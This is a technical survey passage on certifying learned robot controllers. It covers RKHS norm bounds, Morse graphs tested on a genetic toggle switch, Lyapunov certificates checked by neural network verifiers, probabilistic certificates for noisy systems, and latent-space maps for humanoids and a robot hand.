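Frequentist error bounds replace the random draw with a different assumption. They treat φ as fixed and unknown, and require it to belong to a space of functions built from the kernel, known as a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The norm of a function in this space is large if the function varies sharply compared with the kernel. Suppose the engineer knows a number B that is at least as large as the norm of one output. Without measurement noise, and with β = 0 and σ = 1, the prediction μ(x) and the standard deviation s(x) then satisfy

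|φ(x) − μ(x)| ≤ s(x) √(B² − ‖μ‖²), where ‖μ‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y.

With noise-free measurements, this bound is certain to hold at every state simultaneously. It needs no correction for the number of vertices and no separate Lipschitz constant, because the engineer knows μ and s and can bound them over a whole cell. With noisy measurements, the bound holds with a chosen probability, and *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) still assumes that B is known.

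B is hard to find. For 1.5·arctan(x) on the interval from −2 to 2, with the ν = 3/2 kernel and ℓ = 1, the true norm is 2.54. With this value as B and the trials from 1 and 2, the error at 1.5 is at most 0.77. A cautious choice of B = 10 would raise that limit to 4.05, although the function itself stays within ±1.66. *PACSBO* (2024) describes the trade-off in choosing this bound for algorithms that tune controllers safely. Too large a bound causes excessive caution, and too small a bound may lead to unsafe trials.

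The data alone give only a lower limit on the norm, because μ has the smallest norm of all functions that fit the results. The two trials give a limit of 1.72, and an engineer who used this as B would get an error band of zero width everywhere, which is clearly wrong. Five evenly spaced trials give 2.47, much closer to 2.54, but the engineer would not know how much larger the true norm was.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found no practically relevant case where anyone had derived a numerical bound on the norm from realistic prior knowledge. It proposes an algorithm that relies instead on a Lipschitz constant, which engineers can more often relate to a physical system. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data with statistical guarantees, and uses the estimate to tune a controller on a real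 inverted pendulum.

In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) nevertheless write that they know of no earlier method that is both reliable and well founded in theory. They compute ‖μ‖² on denser and denser sets of points and fit the curve c − c′h^b, where h is the largest distance from any state to its nearest data point. The fitted value at h = 0 estimates the squared norm. They prove that the remaining error shrinks as a power of h if the function is somewhat smoother than the space requires. A related procedure estimates an upper bound.

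The method suits a simulator better than a robot because it needs noise-free results from many well-spread starting points. It covers Matérn kernels but not the squared exponential kernel, and it still extrapolates from a fit to finitely many points. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still describes finding a reliable but not overly cautious bound as an open problem.

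A learned controller may violate the norm assumption. With ν = 3/2, the space contains no function with a kink, so no finite B bounds the norm of a time-τ map with a kink. Wenzel and colleagues note that this kind of failure is easy to detect, because the computed norms keep growing as data accumulate.

The Bayesian and frequentist assumptions are also incompatible for the usual kernels. A random draw from a Gaussian process has probability zero of belonging to the function space that the frequentist guarantee assumes, because it is too rough. An engineer therefore can't use the assumption behind one guarantee to justify the other.

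Both kinds of guarantee become less reliable when the kernel is wrong. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) notes that the standard confidence bounds are not valid if the function lies outside the assumed space. However, *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) proves that, for the squared exponential kernel, the frequentist bound stays valid if the engineer's length-scale is shorter than the true one. An engineer unsure of the length-scale is therefore safer choosing a short one, although this widens the confidence band.

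### A test on a system that switches abruptly

Rivas and colleagues tested the Gaussian process method on two systems in a November 2025 paper that appeared at the L4DC conference in June 2026. The first is a genetic toggle switch, a model of two genes whose proteins suppress each other. Production of each protein switches abruptly when the level of the other crosses a threshold. The system has two attractors, and a different protein dominates in each. The second is a variant of the Van der Pol oscillator in which the formula for the force changes at a boundary, but the force itself doesn't jump. It has an unstable rest point and one attractor, a repeating cycle.

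For each system, they simulated 50 trajectories of 10 time units, set τ to 1, and used a grid of 128 × 128 cells. They ran the Gaussian process method at 95% confidence and compared it with a reference map computed from the true equations. The table gives the number of Morse sets, the recurrent components that form the nodes of the Morse graph. The overlap is the area an estimated region shares with the reference region, divided by the area the two cover together.

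| Method | Morse sets, toggle switch | Overlap of the two regions, toggle switch | Morse sets, oscillator | Overlap of the region, oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 9 | 1 and 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Gaussian process | 19 | 0.385 and 0.552 | 2 | 0.973 |
| Grid with Lipschitz constant | 9 | 1.000 and 1.000 | 1 | 0.964 |
| Learned switching model | 9 | 0.980 and 0.996 | 4 | 1.000 |

On the toggle switch, the Gaussian process method broke the dynamics into 19 pieces and recovered the two regions poorly. Rivas and colleagues explain that because the method's kernel assumes smoothness, the confidence sets expand near the thresholds and create false Morse sets. The overlap measure doesn't separate missed states from false positives, so how much of the error is dangerous is unknown.

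Almost every state of the oscillator converges to the cycle, so a map can score well without showing much detail. The Gaussian process scored 0.973, but the Lipschitz method still scored 0.964 after merging the whole structure into a single Morse set. The overlap between the estimated cycle and the reference is better evidence for the Gaussian process, which reached 0.932, compared with 0.094 for the Lipschitz method.

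The toggle switch also violates Vieira and colleagues' assumption that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous. When both protein levels are below the threshold of 3, both rise, and the one that crosses first shuts the other down. Two trajectories that start just on either side of (2.9, 2.9) are therefore far apart after one time unit, with one near (4.2, 1.8) and the other near (1.8, 4.2). The time-τ map has a jump there, which no Lipschitz constant can bound. The result is a reason for caution about robots with contacts or on-off thrusters, but it is weaker evidence about robots whose dynamics change smoothly.

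### Refinement and shorter steps

The toggle-switch test did not include the optional step of adding trials and refitting the model. Rivas and colleagues report that the Gaussian process method performs better with this step or with a smaller τ, but they give no figures for either.

A smaller τ should help because, under the equations, the time-τ map then jumps along less of the diagonal where the two protein levels are equal. With τ = 1, every starting point on the diagonal reaches the switching point within one step, so the jump covers the entire diagonal. With τ = 0.25, only starting points between about 2.43 and 3.57 reach it in time, so the jump covers 19% of the diagonal. That leaves much less of the range for the model to get wrong, although τ must stay long enough for states to move clearly between cells.

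Extra trials near the diagonal would locate the jump more precisely, but a stationary kernel would still fit it poorly because the jump is not smooth.

### Learning a switching model instead

Rivas and colleagues instead start by learning equations for the dynamics. They assume that the state space divides into a few modes, each with its own linear or polynomial formula for the state's velocity. Their algorithm alternates between assigning each data point to a mode and fitting the formulas, both of which are convex optimisation problems. A classifier then draws the boundaries between the modes. Finally, they use the equations to simulate short runs from the corners of each cell and build the Morse graph from the boxes around the runs' end states.

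On the toggle switch, the algorithm assigned every data point to the right mode and recovered the production rates. It placed the boundaries slightly wrong, but the Morse graph still had the same structure as the reference. The learned model had more information than the Gaussian process, because it received the velocity at each data point as well as the trajectories. On a robot, obtaining those velocities means measuring accelerations or estimating them from noisy sensors.

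The method has no confidence level. Its guarantee requires a known bound on the error of the learned time-τ map, and this bound must be smaller than half a cell's diagonal. The engineer can then enlarge each box by that bound to obtain an outer approximation of the true dynamics. For a black-box system, the bound is unknown, as are L and B.

The condition is hard to meet even on the toggle switch. If the learned boundaries move the separatrix slightly, the model sends states between the true and learned separatrices to the wrong attractor. Their predicted end states can be wrong by about 3.5, while half a cell's diagonal is 0.033. The good result on the toggle switch therefore does not follow from the guarantee.

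The choice of formulas also matters. Four linear modes match the toggle switch exactly, and polynomial modes suit the oscillator. A neural network policy may have thousands of linear pieces, but Rivas and colleagues tested only two-dimensional systems with no neural network. Their approach looks most promising when the engineer already knows that the robot has a few distinct modes, such as foot on the ground and foot off the ground.

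## Certifying a region with a Lyapunov function

The grid and Gaussian process methods map the whole working range. If an engineer only needs to know that the robot reaches its goal from some region around that goal, they can try to prove this directly, usually with a Lyapunov function. This is an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory until the robot reaches the goal.

### Why trajectories cannot leave a level set

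A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If the closed-loop system obeys ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, then V changes along a trajectory at the rate

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x).

For a system that moves in steps, the matching condition is V(φ(x)) < V(x). An engineer can check either condition one state at a time, without following any trajectory to its end.

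A level set contains all the states where V is at most some number c. Suppose the set is bounded and lies inside the working range, and V falls everywhere in it except at the goal. A trajectory that starts inside cannot leave, because V would have to rise above c. V also cannot level off at a positive value, because away from the goal it falls at some minimum rate or faster. V therefore tends to zero, and since it is zero only at the goal, the trajectory approaches the goal. The level set is therefore a region of attraction.

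The verification condition in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) requires that, for every state in the level set, V falls and the next state stays in a box around the goal. A fall in V throughout the box is not enough, because V can be lower just outside a near side of the box than in a far corner, so a trajectory can leave the box while V falls. In discrete time, the state could also jump out of the box in a single step.

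### An example with an unknown disturbance

Take the one-dimensional system ẋ = −x + x³. It has rest points at 0 and ±1. States between −1 and 1 move toward 0, and states beyond them run away. With V = x²,

V̇ = 2xẋ = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative whenever |x| is between 0 and 1. Every level set x² ≤ c with c below 1 is therefore a region of attraction, and together these sets fill the whole basin.

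Now add an unknown disturbance d that never exceeds 0.1 in size, so that ẋ = −x + x³ + d. The worst disturbance pushes directly away from zero, which gives

V̇ ≤ −2|x|(|x| − |x|³ − 0.1).

The right-hand side is negative when |x| is between about 0.101 and 0.9456, so from every start with |x| up to 0.945, the state approaches the band where |x| is at most about 0.101, whatever the disturbance does. The state may never reach zero, because a constant push of 0.1 holds it at 0.101. From 0.95 the same push makes the state diverge, so no other choice of V could certify that start.

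The engineer needs only a bound on the disturbance. Li and colleagues' tutorial gives a version for systems that move in steps. If each step removes at least a share κ of V and the disturbance adds at most v, trajectories stay in the level set V ≤ ρ as long as v ≤ κρ.

### Quadratic functions and sums of squares

The simplest choice is a quadratic function from a linearised model. Near the goal, the closed loop behaves like ẋ = Ax for some matrix A. The engineer picks a positive definite matrix Q, solves AᵀP + PA = −Q for P, and sets V = xᵀPx. If the linearised system is stable, V decreases along trajectories near the goal. The engineer then looks for the largest level set on which V also decreases under the full equations.

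The level sets of a quadratic Lyapunov function are ellipses, which may fit the basin of attraction badly. The comparison in *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* included a quadratic function and two neural alternatives. On average, these three covered at most 11.3% of the simulated region for the wheeled robot on one path, 4.0% on the other, and 0.0% for the quadrotor. The paper's own estimates were much larger, but they combine a verified inner region with an outer one tested only on samples.

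Sum-of-squares programs search for polynomials of higher degree, whose level sets can bend. It is hard in general to decide whether a polynomial is ever negative, but a sum of squares never is, and a computer can search for one efficiently. The method writes V as m(x)ᵀQm(x), where m(x) is a fixed list of products of the state variables and Q is an unknown positive semidefinite matrix. Finding Q is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation. In the undisturbed example, the proof for the level set x² ≤ c takes one line:

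−V̇ = 2x²(c − x²) + 2(1 − c)x².

When c is below 1, the first term is never negative inside the level set and the second is positive except at zero, so V decreases.

The method requires polynomial dynamics, so it cannot model the pendulum's torque cap. Richards and colleagues replaced sin θ with a polynomial approximation and optimised a sixth-degree V for a pendulum without a cap. On the capped pendulum, that V certified only a small region. The program also grows quickly with the number of state variables. A list of all their products up to degree three has 9 entries for two variables and 454 for twelve, so Q grows from 45 free entries to over 100,000. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls semidefinite methods computationally infeasible for high-dimensional or high-degree systems.

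Neural networks can represent more shapes of Lyapunov function, but training checks only at sampled states that the function decreases. A separate step has to verify the states in between.

### Growing a safe region from the inside

On hardware, a failed trial may damage the robot. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) gives a method for enlarging a region of attraction using only measurements from inside it. They write the closed loop as ẋ = f(x) + g(x), where f is the engineer's model and g is the model's unknown error. The engineer supplies a Lyapunov function V and a small initial set in which V is known to decrease along the real robot's trajectories.

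A Gaussian process learns g from measurements of ẋ. Because V̇ depends linearly on g, the model also gives a mean m(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for V̇. In each round, the algorithm finds the largest level set in which

m(x) + √β · s(x) < −Lh

at every point of a grid. The left side is an upper confidence limit on V̇, and β sets its width. The margin Lh covers states between grid points, where L is a Lipschitz constant of V̇ and h is the grid spacing. The robot then moves to the state in the certified region where the model is least certain, takes a measurement there, and the next round begins.

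The condition cannot hold very close to the goal, because V̇ approaches zero there. The initial safe set therefore has to cover that region as well as provide a place to start.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, every region found in every round lies inside the true basin. This simultaneous confidence rests on the frequentist assumption that the norm of g has a known bound. The goal must also be an exact rest point of the real robot, and the robot must be able to reach each requested state without leaving the safe region. A pendulum with a weak motor cannot hold still at every angle, so the last requirement restricts where it can take measurements.

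They tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum that could not recover from angles beyond 30 degrees. The engineer's model was linear, left out friction and used a mass of 0.10 kg instead of 0.15 kg. The region computed from that model alone included unsafe states. The algorithm started from angles within 5 degrees and velocities within 10 degrees per second. After 100 measurements, it had certified a larger region that stayed inside the true one, although the grid margin made the estimate conservative.

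The simulation did not use the value of β from the proof. It set √β to 2, about the width of an ordinary 95% interval at a single state. The proof requires

β = 2B + 300γ ln³(n/δ),

where B is the bound on the norm, n is the number of measurements and γ measures how much they can reveal about g. With 100 measurements and δ = 0.05, √β would exceed 360 even if γ were only 1. A band that wide would probably certify nothing beyond the initial set, so the simulation supports the practical method more than the theorem.

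### Learning the shape of the function

Berkenkamp and colleagues fix V in advance, so their region can be no larger than the largest suitable level set of V, however much data the robot collects. Richards and colleagues also learn V. They set V(x) = N(x)ᵀN(x), where N is a neural network whose layers output zero if and only if their input is zero, so V is positive everywhere except at the goal.

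Training alternates between certifying a level set and expanding it. The algorithm finds the largest level set that passes a grid check with a Lipschitz margin, then simulates trajectories that start in a ring just outside it. A trajectory that enters the certified set must converge, so the algorithm labels its start a success. It adjusts the network to bring the successes inside the level set and keep the other starts outside, then certifies again. On a simulated pendulum, the level set grew to cover most of the basin after 18 updates and was larger than the best level sets of the quadratic and sum-of-squares functions.

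This method requires a Lipschitz constant and the ability to run the closed loop, but no formula for the dynamics. It involves deliberately running the controller from starts outside the certified region, and some of these runs fail. Such failures are harmless in a simulator, but on hardware the method lacks the protection that Berkenkamp and colleagues provide. Richards and colleagues suggest expanding the region using a Gaussian process model instead.

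Training can get stuck, so the region is not guaranteed to grow. The method's results also varied widely when Vieira and colleagues compared it with the grid method.

### How a verifier checks every state

Later work has largely replaced the grid check with neural network verifiers, which compute a guaranteed bound over a whole box of states. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the box and bounds each part, a procedure called branch and bound.

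In the undisturbed example, V falls wherever x² − x⁴ is positive. On the interval from 0.5 to 0.9, x² is at least 0.25 and x⁴ is at most 0.656, so the simplest lower bound on the difference is −0.406, which is too low to prove that V falls. Splitting the interval at 0.7 raises the bound to about 0.01 on the left half, which proves that V falls there. The right half needs further splits at 0.8 and 0.85. The resulting four intervals prove that V falls at every state between 0.5 and 0.9, without sampling or a Lipschitz constant.

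The verifier α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds, which are usually much tighter, and processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It needs the controller's weights and a formula for the robot's dynamics. A neural network is therefore a black box to a verifier only when its weights are unavailable, such as when it runs behind a remote interface.

Researchers have also changed the condition the verifier checks. Earlier formulations required V to decrease throughout a box, but *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* reports that a search could always find violations of that condition during training. The paper instead requires V to decrease only inside the level set, which produced the first formal neural certificate for a quadrotor that estimates its state from sensor readings.

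Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train the controller and V directly on the verifier's bounds so that the finished networks are easier to verify. For a quadrotor limited to two-dimensional motion, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the certified region was 16 times larger. For the version that relies on sensor readings, verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours.

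Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, aim for the whole basin using a theorem of Zubov. It concerns a function W that is zero at the goal, rises to 1 at the edge of the basin and satisfies

∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is positive except at the goal. The states with W below 1 are then exactly the basin. In the undisturbed example, W = x² satisfies this with Ψ = 2x², which is why it certified everything. For a robot, a network can only approximate W. Li and colleagues train it on states inside and outside the current estimate, widen the training range as trajectories require, and then remove the violations that a search finds.

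### Run times and the number of state variables

The table combines the results of Li and colleagues in continuous time with those of Shi and colleagues in discrete time.

| System | State variables | Time | Result | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, two torque limits | 2 | continuous | converges to a small set around the goal | about 4 seconds |
| Pendulum on a cart | 4 | continuous | converges to a small set around the goal | 21 hours |
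| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | continuous | never leaves a level set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | discrete | converges to the goal | 49 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a plane, sensor readings only | 6, plus estimation errors | discrete | converges to the goal | 0.8 hours |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | continuous | no proof; over a million sampled trajectories converged | none |

For the two-dimensional systems, dReal, an older general-purpose solver, took 30 to 10,000 times as long as α,β-CROWN. It returned no answer for the pendulum on a cart. For the 12-dimensional quadrotor, a longer search could often find states that violated the Lyapunov condition, even though every sampled trajectory converged.

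The two rows for the planar quadrotor with full state information are not directly comparable. In continuous time, the verifier has to bound products of V's gradient and the dynamics, which is harder than comparing V before and after a step. Li and colleagues also aimed for a far larger region. However, a discrete-time certificate covers only the states at each step, and the step usually only approximates the robot's motion.

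Most continuous-time certificates leave out a small set around the goal, where V falls too slowly to verify. This often matters little in practice, because Li and colleagues prove that trajectories enter this set and stay there.

Work from November 2026 still faces the same limits. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses networks that are positive by construction, so only the decrease in V needs to be verified. It then enlarges the certified region ring by ring without retraining, with experiments on a pendulum and a path-tracking system. One of its networks keeps V between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2 for chosen constants μ and ν. The farthest point on the boundary of a level set is then at most ν/μ times as far from the goal as the nearest point, so a poor choice of constants can rule out a long, thin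 region. *Hyperlyve* (2026) splits V's network into the pieces on which it is linear and checks each one separately. The paper notes that complete branch and bound often requires a prohibitive amount of computation for complex systems in higher dimensions.

### Letting V rise for a while

Requiring V to fall at every moment can rule out functions that would still prove convergence. For example, the map φ(x, y) = (−0.9y, 0.9x) turns the plane by 90 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth. With V = x²/4 + y², a trajectory starting at (2, 0) has V rise from 1 to 3.24 in the first step, then drop to 0.66 in the second. From any starting point, two steps multiply V by about 0.66, so every trajectory converges to zero.

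The level set V ≤ 1 is a recurrent set here, meaning that every trajectory that starts in it returns to it, even if it leaves in between. An engineer can test for recurrence using trials, without a formula for the controller or a function V. Suppose a trial returns to the set after some time and ends at a distance m inside its boundary. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the motion over that time, every start within m/L of the tested one also returns. Enough of these neighbourhoods can cover the whole set, which shows that it is recurrent.

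A set around a repeating cycle is also recurrent, so returning to the set does not prove convergence to the goal. The engineer also has to rule out other attractors, for example by checking that every trajectory enters a small region already certified around the goal. The robot may break a safety limit while it is outside the set. The approach avoids searching for V, but the number of trials still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as in the grid method.

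### Certificates for noisy systems

Random noise can have no upper limit, in which case the bounded-disturbance argument does not apply. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, instead require V to fall on average. If it does so everywhere in the level set V < c except at the goal, a trajectory from x stays in the set and converges with probability at least

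1 − V(x)/c.

A trajectory can leave the set only if V reaches c. If this happens with probability p and we stop each trajectory at the boundary, the average of V is at least p × c. V falls on average, so its average cannot exceed the starting value V(x), and p is therefore at most V(x)/c. Trajectories that never leave converge, because V keeps falling on average.

Suppose the example system has random noise of strength 0.5x, which vanishes at zero. The noise adds 0.25x² to the average rate of change of V, which becomes −2x²(0.875 − x²). V then falls on average for x² below 0.875, so c = 0.875. From x = 0.5, the bound guarantees convergence with a probability of at least 71%. The bound can be very cautious, since the exact probability of converging without leaving the set, which we can calculate because the system is one-dimensional, is about 98%. To guarantee 95%, the system would have to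 start with |x| below 0.21.

A neural V often fails the condition close to the goal. Su and colleagues therefore use a quadratic function in an inner region around the goal, and multiply the probability of reaching that region by the probability of converging from it. On a two-dimensional oscillator, the neural function gave a larger verified region than a quadratic or sum-of-squares function. Noise can also help trajectories converge. Over 10% of 10,000 simulated trajectories converged from one start outside the region where the system converges without noise.

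The convergence result assumes that the noise disappears at the goal. Motor and sensor noise usually persists there, so the robot keeps jittering around the goal. The same averaging argument can still bound the chance that the robot leaves the level set before reaching a small region around the goal.

### When to use a certificate instead of a Morse graph

A Lyapunov certificate is the better choice when failed trials are unacceptable and the engineer already knows a small safe region. The Gaussian process version of the Morse graph learns where the controller fails partly from failed trials, while Berkenkamp and colleagues' method keeps its trials within the safe region. A certificate is also better when the engineer has the equations of the dynamics and the controller's weights, and the state has few variables. A verifier can then prove that the certificate holds for every start in the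 region without running the robot. The proof applies only to the equations, so a disturbance bound has to account for any difference between them and the real robot.

The Morse graph is more useful when the system has several attractors and the engineer wants to know where failed trajectories end up, because a Lyapunov function for the goal gives no information about states outside its level set. Without a formula, the engineer again needs a grid and an estimated Lipschitz constant. The safe expansion also cannot begin without an initial safe set. If the goal is not an attractor, as for the car under LQR, it has no valid Lyapunov function.

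An engineer can also combine a certificate with trials. If a quadratic Lyapunov function certified a small region around upright, the engineer could count a pendulum trial as a success as soon as its trajectory entered that region. Trials could then stop earlier, and the engineer would not have to record a slow success as a failure because the five seconds ran out.

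## Robots with many dimensions, camera input or contacts

Grids and verifiers can handle only a few state variables. At 64 divisions per axis, a grid has 4,096 cells in two dimensions and about 69 billion in six. For a humanoid whose state has 67 numbers, a grid would need about 1.5 × 10²⁰ cells even with two divisions per axis. A camera image has thousands of numbers and still leaves out the robot's velocity.

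However, a robot under a controller usually moves in far fewer independent ways than it has state variables. A humanoid getting up from the floor coordinates its joints, so a few well-chosen numbers may be enough to predict whether it will end up standing. Several groups train neural networks to find such numbers and then map the dynamics in terms of them. Walking robots pose a further problem because their velocities jump whenever a foot hits the ground.

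### Compressing the state to two numbers

Vieira and colleagues applied this idea to Morse graphs in MORALS, a 2023 preprint that appeared at the ICRA robotics conference in 2024. Their example is a system of N variables in which each step replaces x₁ with arctan(4x₁) and halves all the others. The other variables shrink toward zero, so only the sign of x₁ determines which of two attractors the system reaches. With 12 variables, a grid of five cells on the first axis and three on each of the others has about 886,000 cells. In a learned two-dimensional space, about 2,000 cells were enough to find both attractors.

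MORALS trains three networks together. An encoder E turns the robot's state x into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and a decoder D turns the latent state back into a full one. A third network, g, predicts how the latent state changes over a fixed time. Training minimises a weighted sum of three average squared errors:

‖x − D(E(x))‖², ‖φ(x) − D(E(φ(x)))‖² and ‖g(E(x)) − E(φ(x))‖²,

where φ(x) is the state that the robot really reached. The first two errors are small when the decoder can recover the states before and after the motion. The last is small when the latent prediction matches the encoded result. An encoder that sent every state to the same point would make the last error zero, but the decoder could then recover nothing.

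The networks keep every latent variable between −1 and 1, and the method divides this square into cells. Many cells correspond to no real robot state, so the method keeps only those that contain encoded data, plus their immediate neighbours. It then runs g from the corners of each remaining cell, adds a Lipschitz margin and builds a Morse graph in the usual way.

The humanoid's graph had 12 nodes, more than an engineer needs to predict success or failure, so MORALS merges them into three. The lowest nodes that contain the final states of successful trials become the success node. All other nodes that can lead to success become an undecided node, and the rest become the failure node. For the humanoid, these groups had one, four and seven nodes. To predict the outcome of a new starting state, the engineer encodes it and looks up its cell.

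### Results on a humanoid and a robot hand

Of the two largest tests, one used a simulated humanoid getting up from the floor, and the other used recorded data from a real three-fingered robot hand pushing a cube. Precision is the share of starts marked as successes that really succeed, and the rest are false positives. Recall is the share of successful starts that the map marks as successes. The F-score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). All results in the table are for a two-dimensional latent space and trials held back from training.

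| System | Numbers in the state | Training trials | Pairs of states | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 4 | 1,024 | 20,480 | 94% | 85% | 89% |
| Pendulum on a cart, LQR | 5 | 1,440 | 143,281 | 86% | 77% | 81% |
| Humanoid, learned | 67 | 1,000 | 326,384 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Robot hand, learned | 96 | 3,072 | 460,806 | 90% | 97% | 93% |

(The pendulum's state has four numbers here because it consists of the position and velocity of the mass in the plane.)

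The humanoid's scores overstate how well the method separates success from failure, because the controller succeeds from most starts and a map that marked every start as a success would also score well. When Vieira and colleagues used three latent dimensions, the method returned the whole valid space as the success region. That map had a precision of 89%, a recall of 100% and an F-score of 94%, higher than the two-dimensional map's F-score of 91%.

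The map that marks every start as a success has a precision of 89%, so about 89 of every 100 test starts succeeded and 11 failed. If the two-dimensional map was tested on the same mix, it marked about 81 of the successes and eight of the failures as successes, so it correctly excluded only about three of the 11 failures and wrongly excluded about eight successes. The two LQR systems are better evidence for the method because only 15% to 35% of their starts succeed, and marking every start as a success would give a low precision.

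Precision fell on harder versions of the two large tasks, where the controllers succeed from 50% to 65% of the state space. It was 78% for a humanoid with a lower speed limit. For the hand, which now had to lift the cube as well as move it, precision was 65% and recall was 100%. Marking every start as a success would give the same scores if 65% of the starts succeeded. Vieira and colleagues suggest that the noisy cameras tracking the cube may have missed something important.

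The method also needs a fair amount of data. On the pendulum, training on a tenth of the training set, about 100 trials, gave 71% precision and 58% recall. The data must include starts near the boundary between success and failure, or the method finds only one attractor. Vieira and colleagues restarted every training run that found fewer than two attractors, which is reasonable for these tasks but assumes the engineer already knows there are at least two.

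An optional fourth training error uses the trials' outcomes to push apart the encoded final states of successes and failures. It made little difference for the hand and the cart-mounted pendulum, but the F-score fell from 91% to 79% on the humanoid and from 89% to 72% on the pendulum. The paper nevertheless calls the effect minimal and concludes that the method does not need labels.

### Using images instead of the state

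A single photograph of a pendulum at 25 degrees doesn't show whether it is swinging up or down. *V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) therefore encodes short sequences of images. It reduces each image to a black-and-white silhouette of the robot, and its encoder convolves over time as well as height and width, so it can detect motion. The rest follows MORALS, with two changes to the training. The decoder must also reconstruct the next sequence from the predicted latent state, and a contrastive error pulls together latent states from trials with the same outcome and pushes apart those with different outcomes.

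Aladin and colleagues rendered the images in simulation, partly from the MORALS data. For each system, they trained one model with two latent dimensions and one with three. DDPG in the table is a reinforcement learning method, used here to train controllers that work from images.

| System and controller | Precision, 2 dimensions | Recall, 2 dimensions | F-score, 2 dimensions | Precision, 3 dimensions | Recall, 3 dimensions | F-score, 3 dimensions |
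|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, learned | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Pendulum on a cart, LQR | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Pendulum on a cart, DDPG | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Acrobot, DDPG | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Pendulum, LQR | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Adding a third dimension raised every F-score and simplified the pendulum's graph to one success attractor and one failure attractor. For the cart-mounted pendulum, the three-dimensional map separated failures where the pole falls to the left from failures where it hangs straight down.

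The humanoid's three-dimensional map from images is more useful for safety than the MORALS map from full states, although its F-score is lower (0.84 against 0.94). It marked no failing start as a success, whereas the MORALS map marked everything as a success. The smallest counts that fit the published decimals are 182 successful test starts, of which the map from images marked 132 as successes. With no failures among those 132, the zero-failure rule puts the share of marked starts that fail below about 2.2% at 95% confidence, provided the team did not use those starts to choose the model.

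The contrastive error may explain much of this precision. It labels every latent state in a trial with the trial's final outcome, so the encoder learns to predict success directly, as an ordinary classifier would. Aladin and colleagues compare their method only with MORALS, so it isn't clear how much the Morse graph adds.

The map is also sensitive to image noise. When the team added random noise to the humanoid's images and retrained the models, the F-score fell from 0.54 to 0.26 in two dimensions and from 0.84 to 0.30 in three. Aladin and colleagues attribute the drop to the decoder, which could not reconstruct noisy images. They haven't tried the method on a real robot, where lighting, shadows and objects in front of the robot would also affect the silhouettes.

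### What a latent map guarantees

Both methods apply a theorem about outer approximations to the learned network g rather than to the robot. The Lipschitz margin covers the latent states between cell corners, but not errors in g's predictions of the robot's behavior.

The humanoid results suggest that this difference matters more than the margin. When Vieira and colleagues doubled the Lipschitz constant, recall fell from 91% to 56%, and when they quadrupled it, to 48%. Precision rose only from 91% to 92% in both cases. If most of the false positives had come from too small a margin, raising the constant should have made them much rarer.

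Errors also arise when two different robot states share one latent point. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Autoencoding Dynamics*, prove that this must happen whenever the latent space has fewer dimensions than the surface the data lie on. Suppose an encoder compresses the pendulum's angle and velocity, suitably scaled, to a single number. As we go halfway round a circle of states with radius r, the difference between the encoder's values at opposite points changes sign, so it is zero for some pair. The decoder gets the same number for both of these states, which are 2r apart, so its output is wrong by at least r for one of them. The general proof replaces the circle with a higher-dimensional sphere.

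Even with enough dimensions, an encoder can represent some states badly because of the shape of the state space. The two joint angles of an acrobot form a torus, the surface of a ring, which does not fit into a plane without overlaps or tears. Kvalheim and Sontag show that the largest reconstruction error then stays above some fixed value for every continuous encoder and decoder, while the average error can be arbitrarily small. Training minimises the average, so a low training error does not rule out a small set of badly encoded states.

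Two states can share a latent point without harm if they have the same outcome, as in the toy system where only x₁ matters. If their outcomes differ, the map must be wrong about one of them or leave both undecided. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies the same problem in safety filters, which override a controller when they predict danger. If a safe and an unsafe state share a latent point, the filter has to treat them alike, so it can't override the controller in the unsafe state without also overriding it in the safe one.

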